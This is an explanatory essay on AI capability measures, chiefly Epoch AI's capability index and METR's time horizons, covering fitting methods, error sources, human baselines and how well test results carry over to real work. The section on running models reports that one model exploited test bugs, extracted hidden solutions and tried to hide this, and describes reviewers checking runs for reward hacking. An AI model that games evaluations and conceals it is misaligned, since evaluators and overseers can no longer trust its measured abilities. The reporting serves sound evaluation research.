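Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration on the ECI in April 2024 and compares it with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. Both measures show a speed-up, but they differ on its size and date. Some of the difference may come from the units, since Fithian found that a tenfold increase in human working time raises difficulty much less at some task lengths than at others. The agreement is also weaker evidence of a general speed-up than it seems, because both measures contain many tasks that software can check. Around that time, developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning, which works best on such tasks. Faster progress on those tasks would show on both measures even if other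 abilities were improving no faster than before.

The choice of scale also affects whether smaller developers seem to be catching up. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with a maximum, a developer whose effective compute grows more slowly eventually closes the gap with the leader. On the easier benchmark in the example above, two developers whose models are at 140 and 160 on the index score 73% and 95%. Once their models reach 180 and 200, they score 99.3% and 99.9%. The benchmark gap shrinks from 22 percentage points to 0.6, although the models are still 20 index points apart.

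Either scale could be the right one for modeling misuse risk. If an attacker only needs to carry out a fixed task reliably, the percentage is the better guide, and many developers will soon be able to provide that capability. The index is more relevant if harm keeps growing with the difficulty of the tasks an AI model can do, in which case fewer developers will have the most dangerous models.

### METR's index

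METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes its own index, the MCI, alongside the time horizon. The update covers the abilities of public models that matter for accelerating AI research and development. This aim is narrower than Epoch AI's, which is to combine benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. A measure built for METR's purpose should be more useful for the research pathway if its tasks resemble what researchers do. MCI scores are not ECI points, and converting between the two scales requires a set of models with scores on both.

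The hard part is finding suitable tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, describes two that METR used to test judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Judgement of this kind probably matters a great deal in research.

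A task that every model fails adds little to an index that uses the logistic method, because a score of zero shows only that a model's ability is well below the task's difficulty. Until some models succeed, tasks that are easier to check will determine most of the differences between scores, and the index could rise steadily while the ability that limits research does not improve.

### What an index can contribute to a risk model

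A general index is best suited to estimating the overall rate of progress. Suppose other evidence suggests that AI systems will be able to run research projects alone once they are 10 ECI points above the current best. Reaching that level would take 20 months at 6 points a year, or less than nine months at 14 points a year. The index can provide the rate, but it can't show that 10 points is the right threshold.

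A general index can't provide the value of a factor such as the chance of success at a particular step of an attack, because two models can reach the same score with different skills. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on science questions like those in GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single ability score can't reproduce both patterns, so the post uses four. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI score despite being very capable in its field, and it publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cyber.

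Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, illustrates the danger of relying on a general capability index in a cyber risk model. Todd reports that outsiders believed Mythos was on trend on the general index. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate score and concluded that Mythos was a major advance in developing exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into a working attack. A modeller who had tied the exploit step to the general index would have missed the jump. The cyber score is also limited, because its benchmarks mostly test exploit development.

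## Measuring a time horizon

A time horizon expresses a model's ability in the working time of a skilled person, a unit that has meaning outside the test. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Like a capability index, it uses a logistic curve to relate ability to the chance of success. The main difference is that METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people need to complete it, while an index infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores.

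### Building the tasks and timing people

METR's first suite had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST covers a broad range of software work, and RE-Bench consists of research engineering problems in machine learning. The third, SWAA, is a set of short software tasks that METR wrote so it could also measure models from before 2023, which would have failed nearly all the other tasks. Among the suite's longer tasks, training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours.

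Each task must be self-contained, have a result that software can check, and be a single piece of work. METR would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people or copies of a model could solve them at the same time. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

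METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. These people work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of experience on average. The human baseline time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which one slow person affects less than an ordinary average. For times of one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two hours and twenty minutes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, objects that the analysis then treats the baseline average as exact.

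The baseline times are for people new to the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people METR hires to freelancers or new employees, and says they probably take longer than professionals who do equivalent work every day. A bug that takes a contractor two hours to find might take the person who wrote the code twenty minutes.

### Running the model

To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it step by step. Staff choose the scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then move to a separate, larger test set. The model attempts each task six times, compared with around eight in the original study, within a limit on tokens and time.

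Software scores the runs, but people must check for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task properly. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers read those runs and correct any wrong scores. The reviewers also check whether the agent had enough tokens to finish. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

How evaluators count cheating can determine the time horizon they measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, it cheated more often than any other publicly tested model. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how the runs with cheating are counted. METR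 considers none of these values reliable.

### Fitting the curve

Each run provides a task length, in human working time, and a success or failure. METR fits this curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × log₂(horizon / task length)))

The horizon in the formula is the 50% horizon. When a task's length equals the horizon, the logarithm is 0 and the chance of success is one half. The logarithm counts doublings, so a task a quarter as long as the horizon is two doublings below it. The slope sets how steep the curve is. METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

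Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on the first suite. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two values are enough to recover the curve. The longer one is 10.7 times the shorter, which is 3.42 doublings. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so:

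slope = ln(4) / log₂(289 / 27) = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.405

At this slope, every doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.5. The curve predicts that Opus 4.5 will succeed on about 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks.

A typical model on METR's first suite had a steeper curve, with a slope of about 0.6, which makes the 50% horizon about five times the 80% horizon. For Opus 4.5 the ratio was almost eleven. Its 50% horizon was the longest METR had measured, but its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models. Opus 4.5 was therefore a large advance for an attacker who needs only an occasional success on a long task, since the 50% horizon is more relevant there, but hardly an advance for one who needs a step to work most of the time.

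The same curve gives absurd results at very high reliability. A 99% chance of success means odds of 99 to 1, which puts the task length 11.3 doublings below 289 minutes, at about 7 seconds. This figure comes from the shape of the curve and is almost no evidence of how reliably Opus 4.5 does short tasks. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. If three tasks out of 228 were impossible to pass, even a perfect model would score only 98.7%. If a risk model includes a step that must almost never fail, that step needs its own test.

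Opus 4.5's 80% time horizon also falls between 2 and 30 minutes. Fithian found that tasks in this range that take humans longer are barely harder for AI, so a small change in success rates there could shift the horizon a lot.

### What a horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, not how long an agent can work alone. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions and can often write a program in one attempt. An agent could also run for two days on a task that takes a person ten minutes and still fail.

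An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that AI can do a day's work in any job. Employees draw on earlier conversations and knowledge of their organisation, which METR deliberately leaves out of its tasks. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that software cannot score. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so the horizon probably overstates how much ordinary work they can take over.

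The 50% is an average across tasks of similar length, though it is also easy to misread as the chance of success on each task. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes its horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the first suite. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

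This matters for a misuse model because attackers can try again. If every task were a coin toss, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. Suppose instead that GPT-5 succeeds half the time on each task with mixed results. After five attempts, it would solve only about 66% of all tasks, because retrying doesn't help with the third that it always fails. A modeller who treats every task at the horizon as a coin toss will greatly overestimate how much retrying helps an attacker.

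### Horizons in other fields

METR's main suite consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from other groups' benchmarks. Results for individual tasks, or for easy, medium and hard subsets, were enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope. Most published benchmarks report only an overall percentage, which is not enough to determine both, so for these METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, 0.6.

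The assumed slope can change the estimate a lot. Suppose every task on a benchmark takes people one hour, and a model passes 80% of them. With a slope of 0.6, its 50% horizon would be about 5 hours. With a slope of 0.4, close to that of Opus 4.5, it would be about 11 hours. The estimate is more reliable when the model's score is near 50%, because it then requires less extrapolation.

In some fields, the time a task takes humans may be a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25. At that slope, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, and the 50% horizon is about 47 times as long as the 80% horizon. A modeller given only a single horizon in hours would then lack most of the information they need.

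METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the lengths of the horizons differed. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. For example, a model with a 12-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only about 7 minutes in a field where its horizon was a hundred times shorter. Risk modelers therefore can't use a horizon measured on software to set a factor for laboratory work, even if both horizons double at the same rate.

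### Results from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

In January 2026, METR released a second version of its suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). METR added 73 HCAST tasks that had passed its quality checks since the first version and removed 15 tasks, which brought the total to 228. It also updated 53 tasks. The tasks it removed or changed generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that made cheating easy.

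The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of these 31 and used estimates for the rest. It also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running tests, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

The table gives 50% horizons on both suites, with confidence intervals in brackets. The figures through Opus 4.5 are METR's from January 2026.

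| Model | First suite (TH1) | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes (28–94) | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 minutes (48–165) | 121 minutes (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes (68–281) | 214 minutes (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (110–1,268) | 320 minutes (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | about 12 hours (5.3–66) |
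| Claude Mythos Preview | – | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on scoring; unreliable |

In March, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical fitting that had affected its measurements, so the January figures are useful mainly for comparing the two suites. METR also does not measure every leading model. Its list of recent models without a horizon has included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, so the model with the longest published horizon may not be the most capable.

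Adding more long tasks narrowed the uncertainty for the strongest models. For Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate on the first suite to 2.3 times on TH1.1.

GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% from the older suite to the newer one. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different tasks and random variation between runs, and less to the new testing software. GPT-4's estimated horizon fell, so the newer suite also shows a steeper trend.

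A modeller who mixes the two suites can therefore overstate progress. Opus 4.5's horizon is 2.1 times GPT-5's on the first suite and 1.5 times GPT-5's on TH1.1. Dividing Opus 4.5's TH1.1 value by GPT-5's value from the first suite gives 2.3, which is higher than the ratio on either suite.

The testing software can also raise one model's measured horizon and lower another's. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes under Vivaria and 164 under Inspect, while o3 had 94 under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect. Both differences were within the confidence intervals. But when METR compared scores task by task, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better under Vivaria, which suggests they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold or the prompts.

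### Adding longer tasks

TH1.1 began to run out of hard tasks within months. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that, to bracket a model's ability, METR needs tasks the model can solve and tasks it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the suite's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to set an upper limit on its horizon.

The problem is worse at longer horizons. At shorter horizons, dozens of tasks on either side of the 50% point constrain the curve, but only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If a model passes four of those five, horizons of 30 and 100 hours could fit its results almost equally well. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the 16-hour estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is best read as a lower bound.

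According to Newsroom America, METR's update of 20 November 2026 adds more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. In it, METR finds that some AI capabilities are still improving exponentially.

Timing people on very long tasks is expensive. If METR paid three people $100 an hour to complete a 100-hour task, it would spend $30,000 in wages to time one task, and all three might fail. Estimating the times is much cheaper, but the horizon then depends on someone's judgement of how long the work would take. If the estimates for all the longest tasks were twice the true times, a horizon in that range would also be about double its true length.

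Open-ended tasks, such as designing a new AI evaluation, are also harder to score because researchers have to judge the results themselves. People can score far fewer attempts than software can, and they may disagree about what counts as a success. The logistic curve needs a clear pass or fail, so someone has to decide how good an answer must be to pass. A stricter standard would shorten the same model's measured time horizon.

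In October, Fithian had recommended reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots that help show whether the time a task takes people is a good measure of its difficulty for AI, especially as suites add longer tasks. The update by Kinniment and colleagues has one appendix on these diagnostics and another on estimating difficulty and timing people. The change of tasks is a reason to start a new series in a risk model, unless METR has measured some of the same models on both sets of tasks.

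## How large the errors in a time horizon are

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, includes only the uncertainty from the limited number of tasks and from chance variation between runs. It leaves out errors in the human times and in the shape of the fitted curve. Analysts inside and outside METR have estimated the size of most of these errors. These errors can change the newest models' horizons by a factor of two or more, but most have much less effect on the growth rate.

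### Too few long tasks

METR calculates its intervals by resampling. It draws task families, tasks and attempts at random from the existing ones, refits the curve, and repeats this many times to see how much the horizon varies. According to METR's March 2026 research note, the largest source of error is the selection of tasks, often a factor of two in both directions.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is wider than that and lopsided, because the model fails so few of the tasks in TH1.1. The central estimate is 12 hours, and the interval runs from about 5 hours (2.3 times lower) to about 66 hours (5.5 times higher). No task in the suite takes people more than 30 hours, so the top of the interval is more than twice the length of anything METR tested. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gives only a lower bound of 16 hours. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, stressed on Twitter how noisy the measurement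 is.

Running the same tasks more often would not help much, because a model tends either to pass a given task every time or to fail it every time. Eight attempts at one task therefore give far less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen calculate that if METR's fitted curves were right and runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures, whereas the actual figure is 83%.

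But new tasks are expensive. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's original study, told a critic in the comments on abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025) that the team made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, and had already spent over $150,000. METR also relied more on estimated times as the suite grew. The first suite had measured human times for 6 of its 14 tasks of eight hours or more, but TH1.1 had them for only 5 of 31.

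In 2025, the leading models had time horizons between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counts only 14 tasks in that range, all with publicly known topics, so a developer that trained its model on similar problems for ordinary commercial reasons could lengthen the model's measured horizon considerably without meaning to.

The answers to some tasks may also be in the training data. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin matched 35 of the HCAST task families in the first suite to METR's ratings of this risk. Eleven of these families had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks were public. METR later tested part of this concern by removing the 34 TH1.1 tasks whose statements and solutions are both public. Most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

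Almost all of that drop came from the five RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.5 had passed four of them at most half the time, while Opus 4.6 passed those four 86–100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at this type of optimisation problem. Even if it is, these five tasks accounted for nearly five hours of the published horizon.

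### Fitting the curve

In March 2026, METR removed a mistaken penalty on steep slopes that had made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The penalty had also tended to shorten weak models' horizons, so it had made growth look slightly faster than it was.

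The current method still has a second problem. Its logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. The fitting software flattens the whole curve to give those failures a higher probability. This raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

METR demonstrated the effect by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. In its January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) also warns that doing better on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. Both horizons come from the same two fitted numbers, so neither can change independently of the other.

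METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting the data, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model, one of the simplest methods, best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Fithian and Nguyen confirmed that it generally beats METR's standard method, so a modeller who refits METR's public data should probably start with it.

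### Errors in the human times

METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Under the same noise model, the average of three successful attempts would fall within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length 80% of the time. For researchers' estimates of task length, the 80% range is a factor of four. Most of the longest tasks have only these estimates.

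Random errors of this size bias the result for the best models. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times are too high, just as the top scorers in an exam were, on average, a little lucky. A model that passes them gets credit for more hours than it should. METR tried to correct for this by adding extra noise to the human times, watching how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. These are its results for Opus 4.6, with some values worked out from the percentage changes it reports:

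| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | 12 hours | about 1 h 10 min |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Standard fit, corrected for noise | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

All of these changes lower the 50% horizon, and the last change puts it at the bottom of METR's interval. METR is least sure of the noise correction, because adding a similar amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. A cruder check, capping every task at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%.

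Another error in the human times works in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful attempts, but the people who failed would probably have needed longer. Suppose two people finish a task in two hours each and a third gives up after six. The recorded time is two hours. Counting the third person as finishing at six hours raises the geometric mean to 2.9 hours, which is still too low if they needed more time. ErnestScribbler finds that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, which would put Opus 4.6 at roughly 15 to 18 hours instead of 12. If this correction and METR's noise correction were both right and could simply be multiplied, they would nearly cancel, leaving about 10 to 11 hours.

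Witkin's main complaint is that METR timed a small and unrepresentative sample of people, which he considers unscientific. METR recruited its engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks, and by his count the first study used 286 successful attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. He also objects that METR paid people by the hour, which rewards slowness, but the bonuses he describes reward speed. If people earn $80 an hour on a task that takes four hours on average, an extra hour earns them $80, while losing the bonus for the fastest time costs them $320.

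ErnestScribbler's analysis suggests that horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's engineers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals differ from one another. Such a shift would be a serious problem for anyone who reads a horizon as hours of ordinary professional work. Allowing for random uncertainty in the human times has a much smaller effect, widening the confidence intervals by 14%.

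The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. Witkin concludes that METR's benchmark provides almost no information about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers or threaten people's lives. His criticism of the human sample casts much more doubt on the horizons' length in hours than on their trend.

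The trend could still be biased if stronger engineers timed the harder tasks, because the recorded times of long tasks would then be too short relative to those of short tasks. Suppose the times for short tasks are right, but a task recorded as taking eight hours would take a typical engineer 16. A measured rise from one hour to eight (three doublings) would really be a rise from one hour to 16 (four doublings), so the true doubling time would be a quarter shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

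### Human time and difficulty

Even if human completion times were measured exactly, they would not perfectly predict how difficult a task is for AI. Fithian and Nguyen found that difficulty for AI hardly rises across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, so within that range human time is nearly useless for predicting which tasks a model will fail.

Allowing for this flat stretch improved predictions on all twelve measures. The 50% horizons changed most for six GPT-4-era systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. The fitted curves for the strongest systems barely changed.

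Their statistical model also gives each AI system an ability score that does not depend on converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their improved horizons do. METR's chart therefore seems to work well as an index of ability on software tasks, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. This is a good reason to trust the chart's ranking of models more than its time estimates.

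Difficulty could also stay nearly flat, or rise unusually steeply, over some ranges of task length beyond the longest tasks in TH1.1. If it barely rose between 50 and 500 hours, a small improvement in ability could increase the horizon tenfold.

### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

Some analysts have used METR's curves to draw conclusions about when agents fail. The simplest hypothesis is a constant failure rate: the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has already got. The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive material:

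chance of success = 2^(−task length / 50% horizon)

An agent with a two-hour horizon would pass half of all two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. Setting the chance of success to 0.8 and solving for the task length gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × log₂(1 / 0.8) ≈ 0.32 × 50% horizon

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on the first suite. An agent with the same 50% horizon and a constant failure rate would have an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the reported figure for Opus 4.5 was 27 minutes. Opus 4.5 did worse than such an agent would on short tasks, and its fitted curve falls more slowly on long ones.

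In 2025 Toby Ord proposed the half-life reading, in which an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout a task. In February 2026 he concluded instead that the rate falls as the task goes on. If so, an attacker's agent would be more likely to complete a long project than the half-life reading implies.

But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves cannot establish this, because tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour on half of all tasks, and a 10% chance on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within each task. It passes 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks, 43% of three-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate falls by about a quarter from one hour to two, but by only about a sixth from three to four. The decline slows because the long tasks it passes are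 mostly of the easier kind, which makes the agent seem to become more reliable as it goes on.

Zhao shows that if the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a failure rate that rises, falls or stays constant during each task can produce exactly the same logistic curve, given the right mix of easy and hard tasks. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon is 9% of the 50% horizon. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the three possibilities, since even a perfectly measured curve would be compatible with all of them.

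Repeated runs of the same task give some evidence of whether the failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant, the chance that two runs both pass a one-hour task equals the chance that one run passes a two-hour task of the same kind. If the first chance is higher, the failure rate seems to rise during the task. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence that the rate falls. For the five strongest models on the first suite, the results suggested that it rises.

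On TH1.1, nine of ten leading models seemed to have a rising rate in Zhao's main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed. A rising rate could also mean that difficulty increases faster than human time, with no change in risk as the agent works. To settle this, Zhao suggests testing agents on the same task at several lengths, such as the first hour, the first two hours and the whole task. The proof uses classical results in survival analysis, so it seems more secure than the reanalysis, which depends on several assumptions that cannot be verified from the data.

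When a risk modeller uses a horizon to estimate success on much longer tasks, the estimate depends on how success is assumed to fall with task length. For a 16-hour task, METR's fitted curve gives Opus 4.5 a 33% chance of success on the first suite, while a constant failure rate with the same 50% horizon gives 10%. A modeller who needs this number for an attack model should use a test of tasks about that long or, if none exists, run the model with both values.

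### Which statements survive

The order of models is fairly reliable when their horizons are far apart. METR lists horizons on both suites for seven models, from an early GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, and their order is the same on both, although individual horizons changed by as much as 57%. Because models attempt largely the same tasks, an error in a task's recorded time affects them all, so comparisons between models are more reliable than their overlapping intervals suggest. The order is less reliable for models with similar horizons, and it can also depend on the success rate chosen, since Opus 4.5 led at 50% but not at 80%.

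The growth rate can also still be estimated approximately. Changing the suite affected it more than any of ErnestScribbler's adjustments to the human times did. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the first suite to 131 on TH1.1, with an interval of 107 to 161. A modeller should use the whole interval and avoid drawing conclusions from one new model. Opus 4.6's horizon was about twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, but Lee notes that the apparent acceleration may be a statistical artefact.

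The growth rate is this stable only for a fixed definition of the horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers, and finds that this length doubles every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so this measure depends on where the model's falling success rate crosses the humans' falling success rate. If the two curves are nearly parallel, a small improvement in the model moves the crossing point a long way. The two doubling times describe different quantities, so a modeller can't substitute one for the other.

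Evaluators cannot measure the newest model's time horizon precisely, and the choice of how to count runs in which the model cheated adds further uncertainty. A modeller can still use the horizon if the conclusion holds across the whole range of plausible values. Suppose a factor in a risk model increases once AI can complete two-hour software tasks half the time. Dividing the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval by 2.3, in case METR's engineers were unusually slow, still gives 2.3 hours, so the model has very probably crossed that threshold. If the threshold were eight hours, the interval would include values on both sides of it, and the modeller would have to run the calculation both with and without the increase.

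## Whether test results carry over to real work

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would describe performance only on test tasks. Witkin quotes METR's list of the ways those tasks differ from ordinary work. Software scores every task, so few are open-ended or require judging what is worth doing. The agent has no colleagues to coordinate with and no rivals. It rarely has to make a limited resource last, and its mistakes rarely have consequences, whereas an engineer who deletes a customer database can't start again. Real tasks also tend to depend on other tasks. As Lee points out in Understanding AI, their goals can shift partway, and people may disagree about whether the result is a success.

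METR also deliberately leaves shared context out of its tests. An employee fixing last week's forecast knows which forecast it is, who will read it and which figures the finance director distrusts, while an agent knows only what someone has written down for it.

Automatic scoring alone can greatly overstate how much of an agent's work is usable. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bugs from open-source software, and an agent passes if its repair satisfies a set of automated tests. According to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing repairs by recent agents. That rejection rate applies to first drafts, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments from the maintainers and try again.

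### OpenAI's records of its own agents

OpenAI's researchers now delegate tasks to AI agents throughout the day, which gives the company a record of how agents do on real work. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the agents finish these tasks without human help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

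Success rates vary widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. The Russian technology site iXBT also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and test models (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). In broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

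An average success rate over such different activities depends on the mix. Suppose an agent succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth of its work to half, its overall success rate rises from 36% to 52% even though the agent hasn't improved. According to iXBT, OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of its own gains. Such changes could also hide gains, since researchers who trust agents more may give them harder tasks.

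OpenAI made these estimates itself, largely with AI. The first edition of *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes its earlier method. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, measured difficulty by the estimated time a human would need, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 30 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 35 are uncertain, this method gives a success rate of 46%, although the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%.

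OpenAI updated the method for November. The two editions also seem to count different things as successes, because the September successes included tasks in which a researcher had stepped in, among them more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A modeller should therefore not join the two series into one trend.

### Naam's case against test horizons

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses company data to argue that time horizons are far shorter on real work than on tests and grow more slowly. He puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes for tasks inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. Extending METR's trend, with the horizon doubling every 5 ECI points, gives forecast horizons 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

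Part of this gap comes from the forecasts, not from METR's tests. Thirty-three times 16 minutes is almost nine hours, but the longest measured 80% horizon that Naam cites, for Claude Mythos Preview, is four hours, or 15 times 16 minutes. The comparison is still rough, because METR tested that model in early 2026 and OpenAI's staff were using newer ones by October.

The human times may also assume different levels of expertise. METR's are for skilled people new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own experts, a task it rates at 16 minutes could take METR's testers up to 160 minutes, which would reduce the gap to a factor of 1.5. But OpenAI's September description refers only to "a human", and ten is the top of Naam's range. Some of the gap is probably a real difference in difficulty.

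The choice of an 80% success rate matters even more. METR's logistic curve can be drawn through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, if the tasks in each group are treated as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The resulting horizons are rough:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
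| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 80% success, the horizon grows very slowly, as Naam argues. At 50%, it doubles about every 152 days, which is within METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for test horizons since 2023. The 80% values are less certain because they come from extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of 15 minutes, although the October value happens to match Naam's.

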